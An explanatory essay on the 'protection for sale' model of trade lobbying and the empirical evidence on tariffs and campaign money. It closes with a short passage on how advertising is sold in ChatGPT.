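The cloth owners pay $9.1 million for free trade, which they could have had for nothing if nobody had lobbied, because if they offered nothing, the government could turn to the steel owners. The steel owners would pay $17.4 million more for the tariffs they want than for free trade. Those tariffs would waste about $1.65 million, which the government counts as $8.3 million, so it would gain $9.1 million overall. The cloth owners have to pay that much to prevent the deal, and the steel owners have to pay for the same reason.

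This is a prisoners' dilemma, like the one Dixit and colleagues find when lobbies compete for cash. If only one group stopped lobbying, it would lose $19 million instead of $9.1 million. The only visible result in this example is that the government has $18.2 million more in campaign funds.

### Why would lobbies want the government to use tariffs?

Tariffs are a poor way to give people money. Rodrik imagines that American garment workers have enough influence to secure a certain increase in their lifetime wealth. The government could pay the present workers, pay present and future workers, subsidise employment in the industry, subsidise production, or put a tariff on foreign clothes. If each policy gives the workers the same gain, they should not care which one they get, but each policy in this list leaves the rest of the country worse off than the one before it.

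The basic model cannot explain why governments choose tariffs, because it gives them no alternative. *Efficient Choice Among Domestic and Trade Policies in the Grossman-Helpman Interest-Group Model* extends it to a small country that can also tax and subsidise production. The government then uses no tariffs. A production subsidy raises the price producers receive while consumers still pay the world price, so it wastes less than a tariff that helps producers equally. The subsidy formula has the same political fraction as the tariff formula, but divides it by the elasticity of domestic supply. Because this form of help is less wasteful, an organised industry receives a higher price than it would under tariffs alone. If the government can tax and subsidise consumption instead of production, it combines a tariff with a consumer subsidy, which leads to the same domestic prices as the production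 subsidy.

So tariffs survive in this model only if something stops the government from using better instruments. The lobbies may want such a restriction, as Grossman and Helpman argued before Dixit and colleagues did. The example of steel and cloth shows how much it can save them. Suppose that instead of setting tariffs, the government could take up to $50 million from either group and give it to the other at no cost. If the cloth owners offered nothing, the steel owners would pay up to $50 million for the transfer, and the government would lose nothing by making it. The cloth owners would have to pay the government $50 million to prevent this, and the steel owners would have to pay the same to prevent the reverse. No money would pass between the groups, but each would be $50 million poorer. With tariffs, each loses only $9.1 million, because the waste tariffs cause makes the government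 less willing to carry out a threat to favour the other side.

When everyone is organised, as in this example, both groups would do even better under a rule that also banned tariffs. Lobbies have a reason to keep an inefficient policy only if people outside the lobbies pay for it. Even then, Dixit and colleagues conclude only that the organised groups might be better off with it, because the waste also lowers everyone's market income.

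"Protection for Sale" contrasts this with Gary Becker's theory of pressure groups, in which lobbies generally agree on the more efficient instrument because it gets them the same result with less effort. Lobbies in Becker's theory can keep the gains from a more efficient transfer, but in the menu auction those gains may go to the government because the lobbies compete with each other.

It is also unclear how the lobbies would get their restriction. In the model they bid for tariffs separately, but they would have to agree beforehand on which instruments the government may use, and the government would have to respect that agreement even though it could collect more by breaking it. Rodrik makes a similar complaint about this whole family of theories, which compare a country that uses tariffs with one that uses subsidies but explain little about how a country would choose between them.

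Rodrik describes several other explanations. One, from Rodrik's earlier work, is free-riding. A government can direct a production subsidy to a particular firm, but a tariff protects every firm in the industry, including those that did not lobby. Firms therefore lobby less for tariffs, and the total transfer may be small enough to offset the tariff's extra waste. In a model by Coate and Morris, politicians prefer a disguised transfer because an open one would damage their reputations. This works only if voters are unsure both about the politician's motives and about whether the policy might be good for the country. Rodrik doubts that tariffs often meet the second condition, because they are efficient only for a country large enough to affect world prices.

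Feenstra and Lewis explain tariffs without lobbies. They imagine a well-meaning government that wants to protect people from a fall in the price of imports but doesn't know who produces or consumes what. A tariff equal to the fall in price leaves everyone at least as well off as before, and the government can set it without information about individuals. Rodrik finds all these explanations too narrow for something practically every government does.

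## Does the model fit the evidence on trade policy?

Testing the tariff formula takes data on each industry's protection, output, imports and import elasticity, and a way to tell which industries have lobbies. Multiplying both sides of the formula by the elasticity e gives an equation that economists can estimate:

[t/(1 + t)] × e = γz + δIz + error

Here γ = −α/(a + α) and δ = 1/(a + α). As before, t is the tariff rate, z is domestic output divided by imports, and I is 1 for an industry with a lobby and 0 for one without. The error term covers whatever the model leaves out. The model makes three predictions:

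- γ is negative, so protection falls as z rises in industries without a lobby.
- δ is positive, so having a lobby shifts this relationship in the industry's favour.
- γ + δ is positive, so protection rises with z in industries with a lobby.

The same two estimates give the share of the population in organised groups, α = −γ/δ, and the welfare weight, a = (1 + γ)/δ.

### American trade barriers in 1983

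Goldberg and Maggi studied 107 American manufacturing industries using data from 1983. They looked at non-tariff barriers, such as quotas and anti-dumping duties (extra charges on imports that foreign firms sell unusually cheaply), rather than tariffs, because governments negotiate tariffs with one another and the model describes a government acting alone. They measured protection by the *coverage ratio*, the share of an industry's imports that faces at least one such barrier. It averaged 13%, and it was zero in 39% of the industries.

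The coverage ratio does not show how severe a barrier is. Barriers covered only 7% of car imports, but Goldberg had earlier estimated that Japan's limits on its car exports acted like a tariff of about 60%. The two economists therefore repeated their analysis assuming that true protection was two or three times the ratio.

To decide which industries had lobbies, Goldberg and Maggi looked at donations from political action committees, the funds through which American companies support candidates. Every industry had donated something, so on a literal reading of the model all of them were organised. But companies also donate for reasons unrelated to trade, so Goldberg and Maggi counted an industry as organised only if its donations exceeded a threshold, which the paper gives as $100 million. They chose that level because few industries were close to it. Machinery, chemicals and transport equipment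 counted as organised, while toys, musical instruments and leather goods did not.

Their main estimates are γ = −0.0093 and δ = 0.0106. Both have the predicted sign and are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce estimates so far from zero. The sum of the two is positive, as predicted, but not statistically significant. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that organised industries differ from unorganised ones than to the claim about how protection varies among organised industries.

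Earlier studies had found more protection in industries with more imports, which seems to contradict the model. Goldberg and Maggi explain that those studies estimated a single relationship between imports and protection for all industries. Protection rises with imports in unorganised industries and falls slightly in organised ones, so an average across both can easily show it rising. When Goldberg and Maggi ignored the distinction, they got the same result as the earlier studies.

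The weight on welfare was surprisingly high. In their 1997 working paper, Goldberg and Maggi estimated it at 50 to 88 times the weight on payments. In the published version, welfare has 0.981 to 0.986 of the total weight, so a, the ratio of the two weights, is between about 52 and 70. If a is 70, the government would accept a dollar of damage to general welfare only in return for about $70 in payments. When a is this large, it is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates, and Imai and colleagues get 93 from the published values of γ and δ. Even so, Goldberg and Maggi rejected the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. They also estimated that lobbies represented 84% to 88% of the population, but in one version the 95% confidence interval ran from 41% to an impossible 126%.

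If the model is complete, nothing else about an industry should help explain its protection. Goldberg and Maggi added growth, market concentration, recent changes in imports and other variables, and none significantly improved the fit, although employment and unemployment came close. But the model's own variables don't improve the fit much either. Compared with an equation with only a constant, they raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −134.9 to −132.04. By the standard test, irrelevant variables would raise it at least that much about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off.

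### The same signs elsewhere

Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, tested the model on American non-tariff barriers from the same year, but classified industries differently. They counted a broad group of industries as organised if donations within the group rose with imports. Their equation also includes trade barriers on each industry's inputs, because the model predicts more protection for industries whose inputs are protected.

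They found the predicted signs too, with γ at about −0.00031 and δ slightly larger in size. These values imply that a is about 3,200 and that lobbies represent 98% of the population. The two studies examined the same country's barriers in the same year, but their values of a differ by a factor of more than 30.

Evidence from outside the United States also supports the model. Bown and Tovar (2011) found that India's tariffs in 1990, just before a major reform, were consistent with it. Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubaşoğlu (2002) found the predicted pattern in Turkey, in a study that compared democracy with dictatorship, and McCalman found it in Australia.

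Some of these successes are puzzling. *Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008) discusses a study of the European Union by Belloc, who counted industries as organised if they took part in the European Commission's meetings on tariffs. The results fit the model, although the rules prohibit campaign contributions to the officials who set tariffs. Perhaps industries were making hidden payments, or perhaps the equation can fit well even where nobody is paying for protection.

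### A simulated world where nobody pays

Imai and colleagues explored that possibility in their 2006 paper. They created 200 artificial industries, each made up of six smaller ones, and used random numbers to determine demand, supply and which of the smaller industries were organised. Only organised industries could get a quota, which limited imports to a certain level if they would otherwise have exceeded it.

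This rule resembles real laws that let industries ask for protection when imports surge, since organised industries may find the procedure easier. But nobody in the simulation pays the government, and the government does not weigh payments against welfare. The economists chose the settings so that the artificial industries roughly matched real ones in how many were organised, how common barriers were and how output compared with imports. They then applied Goldberg and Maggi's method.

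| | Real industries (Goldberg and Maggi) | Simulated industries (Imai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| γ | −0.0093 | −0.0073 |
| δ | 0.0106 | 0.0112 |
| Implied welfare weight, a | 93 | 88 |
| Implied share in organised groups, α | 88% | 65% |

All three signs match the protection-for-sale model's predictions. The welfare weight is also about as high as in the real data, although the simulated government has no preferences for it to measure.

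These results come from the form of the equation. In the simulation, an industry gets protection only if it is organised and its imports are large. Large imports mean a low z, so protection tends to fall as z rises, which makes γ negative. Organised industries also get more protection than unorganised ones with the same z. The equation has no separate term for having a lobby, so this difference can appear only in δ, which is therefore positive. Whether the sum is also positive depends on the simulation's settings and the method of estimation. The economists got similar results when they replaced the quota with a 10% tariff.

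One of Goldberg and Maggi's checks partly addresses this objection. They added a constant and a separate term for having a lobby. Neither was significant, and γ and δ kept their signs and changed little. When Imai and colleagues did the same with 200 simulated industries, the new terms explained the pattern instead, and γ and δ lost their significance. The real data therefore fit the protection-for-sale model better than this simulation did. But with 1,000 simulated industries, γ and δ remained significant, again with the predicted signs.

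A later paper, *A Quantile-based Test of Protection for Sale Model* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2010), tests the model without deciding which industries are organised. According to the model, among industries with the same z/e, the most protected are probably those with lobbies. So among the most protected industries at each value of z/e, protection should rise with z/e.

In Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data, the relationship is flat among the least protected industries, many of which have no barriers at all, and becomes negative among more protected ones. The simulated data show a similar pattern, except that the slope does not keep getting steeper. Because the model's prediction fails in real data, this is stronger evidence against the model than the simulation alone. But the evidence relies on the same coverage ratios as the earlier studies, and on elasticities from a source in which half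 the estimates have the wrong sign or are statistically insignificant.

### Who has a lobby, and what else does the government want?

The theory itself gives a reason to doubt that donations can be used to identify lobbies. A lobby has to compensate the government for the protection it gets, so one that gets little protection may pay very little. Imai and colleagues report an example in which this happens to organised industries with large imports, which Goldberg and Maggi's threshold would wrongly class as unorganised. In the same example, donations fall as imports rise, which is the opposite of what Gawande and Bandyopadhyay looked for. These mistakes depend on z, which is also in the equation, so the usual statistical correction cannot remove the resulting bias.

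Ederington and Minier (2008), in *Reconsidering the empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model of endogenous protection*, point out that researchers explain donations from supposedly unorganised industries as lobbying over domestic policy, even though the tariff formula assumes that the government has no domestic policy to offer. If the government can subsidise production, the model predicts no tariffs at all, which leaves no pattern to test. If production subsidies cost more to administer than tariffs, the model predicts tariffs again, but their size depends on how much consumers buy and how strongly they respond to prices, and not on the ratio of output to imports that the tests rely on.

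A second inconsistency concerns the import subsidies that the model predicts for unorganised industries. Most of the industries that researchers class as unorganised receive protection instead, and researchers let the error term or a constant account for this. Ederington and Minier argue that any missing political motive belongs in the government's objective. Suppose the government gets an extra benefit from protecting an industry, and let g be that benefit per unit of the industry's output. The formula becomes

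t/(1 + t) = [(I − α + g)/(a + α)] × (z/e)

An unorganised industry now gets protection only if g is greater than α, and in that case its protection rises with z/e for a given g. But in the earlier tests, a negative relationship between protection and z/e in unorganised industries counted as evidence for the model.

Ethier (2006), in *Selling 'Protection for Sale'*, complains that researchers have not tested some of the model's most distinctive predictions, including that governments systematically subsidise imports that compete with unorganised industries and tax those industries' exports. Export taxes would make a particularly good test because trade agreements rarely restrict them, although the U.S. Constitution bans them, so the test can't be run on American exports.

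Ethier also offers a simpler model that makes the predictions researchers have confirmed, without predicting import subsidies. In it, the government helps an organised industry until the harm to consumers reaches a limit, and otherwise leaves trade alone. Ethier calls the evidence on how protection varies among organised industries powerful, but Goldberg and Maggi found only weak support for the prediction about this variation.

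Goldberg and Maggi explain the absence of import subsidies in their data by noting that a coverage ratio cannot be negative, so the data could not have shown a subsidy even if there was one. The data therefore can neither refute nor confirm import subsidies, one of the model's central predictions.

### Can better versions of the model rescue it?

Some of the model's supporters think the problem is a mismatch between a theory of tariffs and data on other barriers. Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann (2005), in *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing*, note that a tariff raises revenue for the government but a quota may not. If Japan agrees to limit its car exports, American buyers pay more for each car and Japanese firms keep the difference. Let c be the share of this money that stays with the importing country's government, and let t be the tariff that would raise the price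 by the same amount. The equation for a quota is then

[t/(1 + t)] × e = (1/c) × [(I − α)/(a + α)] × z − (1 − c)/c

When c is 1, this is the original equation. When c is lower, the final term reduces protection in every industry, because the government has to count the lost revenue as a cost.

Using American data for 1983, Facchini and colleagues estimate c at 72% or 75%, depending on the method. The estimated share of the population in organised groups falls to 34%, which is more plausible than Goldberg and Maggi's figure, but the welfare weight remains very high. They also apply the method to tariffs, where c should be 1 because the government keeps all the revenue, and their estimate is not significantly different from 1.

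However, when they add a separate term for having a lobby, the coefficients on z and Iz both switch signs. This is a problem for the model, because the surge simulation suggests that the predicted signs may arise from leaving that term out.

*Costly Revenue-Raising and the Case for Favoring Import-Competing Industries* (Matschke, 2005) returns to tariffs, using data on 194 American industries in 1983. Although governments negotiate tariffs, Matschke argues that negotiators often aim to cut all of them by the same percentage, which preserves the pattern across industries. The basic model does badly on these data, giving the wrong sign for γ and implying that organised groups contain minus 7% of the population.

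Matschke's version adds the cost of collecting other taxes. A government that needs revenue then has a reason to tax imports even if no lobby asks it to, and export subsidies become less attractive. This helps explain why governments restrict trade more often than they promote it. The estimates now all have the predicted signs, with 39% of the population in organised groups and a equal to 112. Raising a dollar through other taxes costs an estimated 4 cents more than raising it through a tariff. All of Matschke's checks support this extra cost, but most of the estimates of α and a are no longer statistically significant when the equation includes a constant.

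Another response is to accept that every industry is organised, since every industry donates. Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubaşoğlu (2006) do this when they examine whether the model can give realistic parameter estimates. The equation then has only one slope, (1 − α)/(a + α), which is not enough to determine both a and α, so they choose plausible values for α and calculate a from each. If the slope were 0.02, for example, a would be about 35 with 30% of the population in organised groups, but only about 4 with 90%.

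This approach gives lower and more believable welfare weights. Ederington and Minier object that it also predicts that protection rises with z in every industry, whereas earlier studies consistently find a group of industries in which protection falls as z rises.

In most of these studies, donations affect the estimate of a only by helping to determine which industries count as organised. Imai and colleagues describe an exception by Kee, Olarreaga and Silva, who studied foreign lobbying for tariff-free access to the American market. They compared the contributions with the tariff revenue the government gave up, and concluded that the government valued contributions about five times as much as welfare, which makes a about 0.2. Economists have suggested several reasons why most studies find a high value of a, including that donations may buy access instead of policy, but the range of estimates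 is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

### Working backwards from tariffs

A newer approach does not require researchers to decide who is organised or how lobbying works. Adão, Costinot and colleagues (2023), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, start with the tariffs and infer whom they favour. For each good g, they write the tariff as

t(g) = −Σ β(n) × E(n, g) + other motives

where E(n, g) is the effect of a small increase in imports of good g on person n's real earnings, compared with the average effect, and β(n) is the value that policy places on giving that person more money. If tariffs tend to be high on goods whose import would hurt metalworkers, for example, the method gives metalworkers a high weight.

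The method assumes that no other available set of trade taxes would make someone in the country better off without making anyone else worse off. The menu auction has this property, but so do several theories based on voting.

To estimate the effects on earnings, Adão and colleagues built a detailed model of trade and production in American states and industries. They checked its predictions against actual changes in earnings during the trade war with China that began in 2018. They then estimated the weights from the tariffs of 2017, before that war.

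Most people's weights are fairly similar, but workers in a few industries have much higher weights. A dollar for someone at the 90th percentile of the weights counts as much as $1.08 for someone at the 10th, and at the 99th percentile it counts as much as $1.91. In clothing, textiles and metals, the three most favoured industries, a worker's dollar counts about five and a half times as much as the average person's. States differ much less, and a dollar in Idaho, the most favoured, counts only 8% more than one in West Virginia, the least favoured.

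These weights are hard to reconcile with the earlier estimates of a. In the protection-for-sale model, a dollar for an organised group counts (1 + a)/a times as much as a dollar for anyone else. If a is 50, that is only 2% more. For a dollar to count five and a half times as much, a would have to be about 0.2. The comparison is rough, because the studies use different kinds of barriers from different years. The gap may be partly because the original model gives all organised industries the same weight, while the newer method allows a few to have far more influence.

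Adão and colleagues find that favouring some people over others accounts for 30% of the variation in tariffs across goods. Of this, 27 percentage points come from differences between industries and 3 from differences between states. If trade policy gave everyone's welfare the same weight, people in the most favoured tenth of region-industry groups would lose about $2,400 per worker a year to those in the least favoured tenth. Industries that lobby heavily on trade gain almost $5,000 per worker a year from this favouritism, while spending less than $100 per worker on lobbying. The gains from living in a swing state are about a tenth as large.

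The June 2026 version of the study reaches similar conclusions. According to Chicago Booth's *Which Sectors Have Benefited from Tariffs?*, lobbying explains about one-fifth of the variation in gains and losses across industries and regions, and people in swing states do not gain significantly more than others. The most favoured states are now Florida, Vermont and Wyoming instead of Idaho, but differences between states are still small.

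The same four economists have extended the method to other countries (Adao, Becko and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that countries value a transfer to foreigners only 25% less, on average, than one to their own residents. Countries that give foreigners more weight also tend to receive more weight from them. The basic protection-for-sale model does not allow for this, because its government cares only about its own citizens and the payments it receives. The finding supports Goldberg and Maggi's concern that tariffs reflect agreements between governments as well as pressure from lobbies at home.

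The revealed weights fit the idea that organised industries get better treatment, but they do not show that the industries paid for it. Heavy lobbying may win protection through information or access, and industries that already have protection may lobby more because they have more to lose.

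## Is lobbying really a purchase, and why is so little paid?

If American industries buy their tariffs, they pay little for them. Adão and colleagues estimate that the industries that lobby heavily on trade gain roughly 50 times what they spend on that lobbying. The economist Gordon Tullock raised the general problem in 1972, when he asked why there was so little money in politics if policy was for sale. American campaigns then cost about $200 million, while government policy affected hundreds of billions of dollars.

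Thirty years later, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the puzzle intact. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, and the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Single industries show the same gap:

| Industry | Campaign contributions | What the government provided |
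|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in contracts (2000) |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) |
| Crops | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports (2000) |
| Dairy | $1.3 million (2000) | almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 act) |
| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | more than $5 billion over five years |

The defence figure exaggerates the gap, because contractors keep only the profit after building the weapons. Sugar is a clearer case, because the subsidy transfers money from consumers to producers. Congress voted 267 to 146 to keep the sugar subsidy. One estimate is that without the industry's contributions, it would have voted 210 to 203 to end it.

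Legal limits do not explain the small sums. A political action committee could give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle, but the average contribution was $1,700, and only 4% of contributions were close to the limit. Two-fifths of the 500 largest American companies had no such committee.

In a menu auction, a lobby without rivals pays just enough to make up for what the government loses by adopting a policy, even if the policy is worth more to the lobby. Ansolabehere (2013), in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, describes an even better position for a donor, in which many politicians compete for one firm's support and a tiny contribution earns an enormous return. Returns that large ought to attract other donors, but most firms give nothing.

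### Do politicians need the money?

Goldberg and Maggi estimate that the American government values welfare more than 50 times as much as payments. Such a government would sell few favours, which could explain why lobbies spend little in total, but it should charge a great deal for the favours it does sell. If only 1% of the $1.1 billion a year that consumers transferred to the sugar industry was waste, a government with a welfare weight of 50 would want 50 × $11 million, or $550 million a year, in return. The industry contributed far less than that.

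The welfare weight measures how much politicians value welfare relative to payments, so it can be high because they have little use for another dollar from a lobby, even if they are not public-spirited. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, find that the weight varies between countries and look for the causes in their political and economic institutions.

US politicians can get money elsewhere. Ansolabehere and colleagues estimate that individuals supplied $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, with 21 million people giving an average of about $115. Candidates also turn mainly to individuals when a race becomes expensive. Individuals supplied 48% of the money in safe House seats and 60% in close races, while political action committees supplied 46% and 31%.

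These donors may enjoy taking part in politics, as others enjoy giving to charity. The three economists found that 94 top executives at large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay to political campaigns, close to the 0.04% of national income given by the whole country. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending rose roughly in proportion to personal income. Once they accounted for income, state government spending had no effect on campaign spending, although donors who were buying policy should give more when the government has more to give out.

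Enjoyment explains most campaign money, but companies presumably give for other reasons. If they are buying votes in Congress, the purchases are hard to detect. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies and found that in three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. They then examined how often House members voted with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, from 1978 to 1994. When they compared different members, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with at most 2 more points on a 100-point scale, while a difference in party was associated with more than 30. When they followed the same members over time, the effect of money disappeared. Recorded votes are only part of lawmaking, though, and a donor may care more about a clause that never gets its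 own vote.

Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times as much as their committees gave to campaigns. Counting this money makes the total spent on influence less tiny, but it fits the menu auction model poorly because it goes to lobbyists, whereas in the model the politician receives the payment.

### Do opposing lobbies cancel out?

Some producers want low tariffs, such as carmakers, who buy steel. The original protection-for-sale model includes opposition to tariffs only from lobby members as consumers, so Gawande and Krishna (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over US Trade Policy*, add industries that buy from one another. Let A be the amount of a good that domestic industries use as an input, and B the part of A that organised industries use. The tariff formula becomes

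t/(1 + t) = [(Ix − B) − α(x − A)] / [(a + α)me]

As before, x is output, m is imports, e is the import elasticity, I is 1 for an organised industry, α is the share of people in organised groups and a is the welfare weight. If no industry uses the good as an input, A and B are zero and the formula reduces to the original. In an earlier example with a = 5, an organised industry received a tariff of about 36%. If organised industries bought half of that industry's output, and no other industry bought any, the tariff would be about 15%.

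The buyers' influence could therefore explain the high estimates of a. If it cancels out the sellers' influence, trade will be close to free even when the government would sell protection cheaply. An economist who overlooked the buyers would conclude that the government cared deeply about welfare.

Gawande and Krishna tested this on about 400 American manufacturing industries, using data from around 1982. Industries with organised buyers did get less protection, and the buyers' effect was larger than the theory predicted. But the welfare weight remained very high. It was between 240 and 700 without the buyers, depending on how many industries counted as organised, and between about 125 and 515 with them. Other manufacturers bought an average of 36% of an industry's output, so inputs were common enough to matter. But the test depends on the same coverage ratios and donation thresholds that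 caused problems in earlier studies.

*Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2005), an extended version with data from more than 40 countries, reports that accounting for lobbying competition substantially changes the estimates of how much governments care about welfare.

Even if opposing lobbies fully explained why tariffs are low, they would not explain why payments are low. In the earlier example of steel and cloth, the government's receipts rose from $8.3 million when one group lobbied to $18.2 million when both did.

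### Is access what donors buy?

A meeting with a legislator should cost much less than a law, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors do get better meetings. In 2013, CREDO Action, which ran the experiment, sorted congressional offices into groups of three with similar legislators. It emailed one randomly chosen office in each group to ask for a meeting with "local campaign donors". It sent the other two the same email, but with "local constituents" in place of "local campaign donors".

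| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" clearly affected how senior the person at the meeting was, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether there was a meeting. The percentages are based on small numbers. A member or chief of staff agreed to attend in 8 of the 64 offices that expected donors and 3 of the 127 that expected constituents. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

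The emails did not mention donations to the legislator, so the office had no particular favour to return. It may have hoped for a donation later, or taken the word "donor" as a sign that the group was serious about the issue. The experiment provides little evidence about policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Kalla and Broockman consider that too few to show whether access won support for the bill.

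Donors may not get special treatment everywhere. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. But public bodies must by law answer such requests, while a congressional chief of staff can decline a meeting for any reason.

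If donors are paying for access, comparing their contributions with the full value of a policy is a mistake. A 1986 estimate put an hour of a legislator's time at about $10,000. A sugar producer who spends that on a meeting gets a chance to make an argument the legislator may already have heard.

### Do lobbyists mostly help their friends?

Lobbying could also be cheap because the legislator already wants what the lobbyist wants. Hall and Deardorff compare lobbyists' help to a matching grant, which adds to what the recipient already contributes. Nobody has to pay a legislator from a steel town to support steel tariffs, but she may need someone to draft the amendment.

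Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, work out what this would mean for tariffs. In their model, each legislator wants the tariffs that are best for her own district, and national policy is a weighted average of what the legislators want. A district wants a tariff on steel if its share of steelworkers is larger than its share of the population. Lobbyists do not change anyone's mind. They give resources to the legislators who already favour their industry, and those legislators then have more weight. The tariff is

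t/(1 + t) = θ(z/e)(DΩ − 1)

where θ is the share of the industry's income that goes to workers, z is output divided by imports, and D is the number of districts. Ω is the average weight of the legislators who represent the industry's workers. If every legislator has the same weight, Ω is 1/D and the tariff is zero.

Suppose there are ten districts, and half of all steelworkers live in one of them while the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. Steel lobbyists help that district's legislator, whose weight rises from 10% to 12%. If θ is 0.6 and z/e is 2, steel gets a tariff of about 12%. A glass industry with the same figures, and with workers in the same places, also gets a tariff of about 12%, without lobbying. An economist comparing the two industries would conclude that lobbying had no effect.

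Serlin and You argue that this is one reason earlier studies found such high welfare weights. Those studies compared industries that lobbied with industries that did not, but some of those that did not were benefiting from their neighbours' lobbying. The other reason is that legislators also answer to constituents who would bear the cost of a tariff, which limits what any amount of help can achieve.

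To test the model, they measured how far each American manufacturing industry shared its locations with industries likely to lobby. Between 1989 and 2016, an increase of two standard deviations in this measure was associated with tariffs higher by 17% or 24% of the average tariff, depending on the tariff measure. They found similar results when redistricting changed which industries shared a legislator without any factory moving. Legislators who received more lobbying were also in contact more often with the U.S. Trade Representative, the main federal agency for trade policy.

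Many studies find that interest groups lobby their allies more than their opponents. Serlin and You consider this inconsistent with buying policy, because only reluctant legislators would need to be paid. That conclusion is too strong for a menu auction with rival bidders. In the steel and cloth example, the government already wanted free trade, but both groups still paid for it because each had to match the other's offer. The effect on neighbouring industries is better evidence against a purchase, since a steelmaker has no reason to buy a tariff for glass.

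### Who gets organised?

All these accounts need to explain why some groups lobby and others do not. The classic explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A policy that helps a group also helps members who did nothing to get it, so each member would like the others to do the work. Little gets done in a large group with small individual stakes, because almost everyone reasons this way, but one member of a small group with large stakes may gain enough to pay for all the lobbying.

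The sugar subsidy transfers $1.1 billion a year to producers, or about $4.40 from each of roughly 250 million Americans. A consumer who gave $100 to a campaign against the subsidy would need more than 20 years to recover it, even if that gift alone ended the subsidy. A producer who received 1% of the transfer would get $11 million a year, more than fifty times the whole industry's 1985 contributions.

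Free-riding may also help explain why organised industries pay so little, because each firm would rather let its competitors pay. But industries with many firms can still organise. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2009) found that firms in more competitive American industries tend to lobby more through a trade association and less on their own.

Olson's argument matters for the menu auction because the auction is efficient only for those who bid. Suppose a decision would bring producers $60 million and cost consumers $100 million. If the consumers could offer their full stake, they would win. If free-riding leaves them with only $30 million to offer, the producers win, and the country is $40 million worse off. *When Olson Meets Dahl* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2020) connects the two theories by tracing inefficient policy to groups that form inefficiently.

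Devashish Mitra's 1999 model explains which groups become lobbies by adding a step before the auction. In Voss and Schopf's account (*Special Interest Politics*, 2016), each group first decides whether to pay a fixed cost to organise, comparing that cost with what it would gain from lobbying, after contributions, given which other groups are organised. If groups differ only in their costs, those with the lowest costs organise first. Suppose the first group to organise would gain $10 million, the second $7 million and the third $4 million, and their costs of organising are $2 million, $5 million and $6 million. The first two organise, but the third does not because its cost would exceed its gain.

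This result holds only if the gain from organising shrinks as more groups do it. In the steel and cloth example, the gain grows slightly. A group that lobbies alone gains $9.1 million, while a group that organises when its rival already has a lobby reduces its losses by $9.9 million. If organising costs $9.5 million, the country can end up with no lobbies or with two. It has free trade in both cases, but in the second the two groups have spent $37.2 million on lobbies and contributions.

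### Does it matter how the deal is made?

Like Goldberg and Maggi, many economists replace the auction with a negotiation that leads to the same policy. Voss and Schopf work out how the payments differ. In the auction, a lobby pays for the loss its presence causes the government and the other lobbies. In a negotiation, everyone shares the gains from an agreement, so the payments depend on bargaining power and on what the government would do if talks failed.

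Negotiation offers another possible answer to Tullock. Suppose every industry has a lobby, and the government would choose the best policy for the country if negotiations failed. The lobbies' demands cancel out, so an agreement would lead to that same policy, and nobody has reason to pay for it. In the steel and cloth example, the government's $18.2 million would fall to zero. Grossman and Helpman doubt that such talks would happen, because a policymaker would not want to be seen "openly peddling her influence". The government might also threaten a worse policy to collect more, but the lobbies would have to believe the threat.

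With a single lobby, negotiation can make influence more expensive. In an earlier example, steelmakers without rivals paid $20 million for a 40% tariff that was worth $40 million to them. If they had to negotiate with a government of equal bargaining power, they would get the same tariff but pay $30 million, halving their net gain to $10 million.

Offers and negotiation lead to the same policy only if the same groups lobby in both cases. Voss and Schopf show that when groups decide for themselves whether to organise, the two methods usually produce different lobbies and therefore different policies. Suppose it would cost the steelmakers $15 million to organise. They would form a lobby and get their 40% tariff if they could make the government an offer, but if they had to negotiate, they would not organise and the country would have free trade.

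## What can sponsors buy from AI assistants today?

OpenAI's published rules for selling advertising in ChatGPT make it fairly clear what a sponsor gets for its money. With lobbying, economists have to infer what lobbies are paying for, because nobody publishes prices for tariffs.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and began showing adverts to some American users on 9 February. The adverts appear below ChatGPT's answers and are labelled as sponsored. Each has the sponsor's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link.

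OpenAI shows adverts only to people on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. It does not show them to anyone it believes is under 18. Free users can turn adverts off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026), OpenAI reported $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), tens of thousands of advertisers, and more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, adverts were available in 89 countries, and weekly users had passed 1.2 billion.

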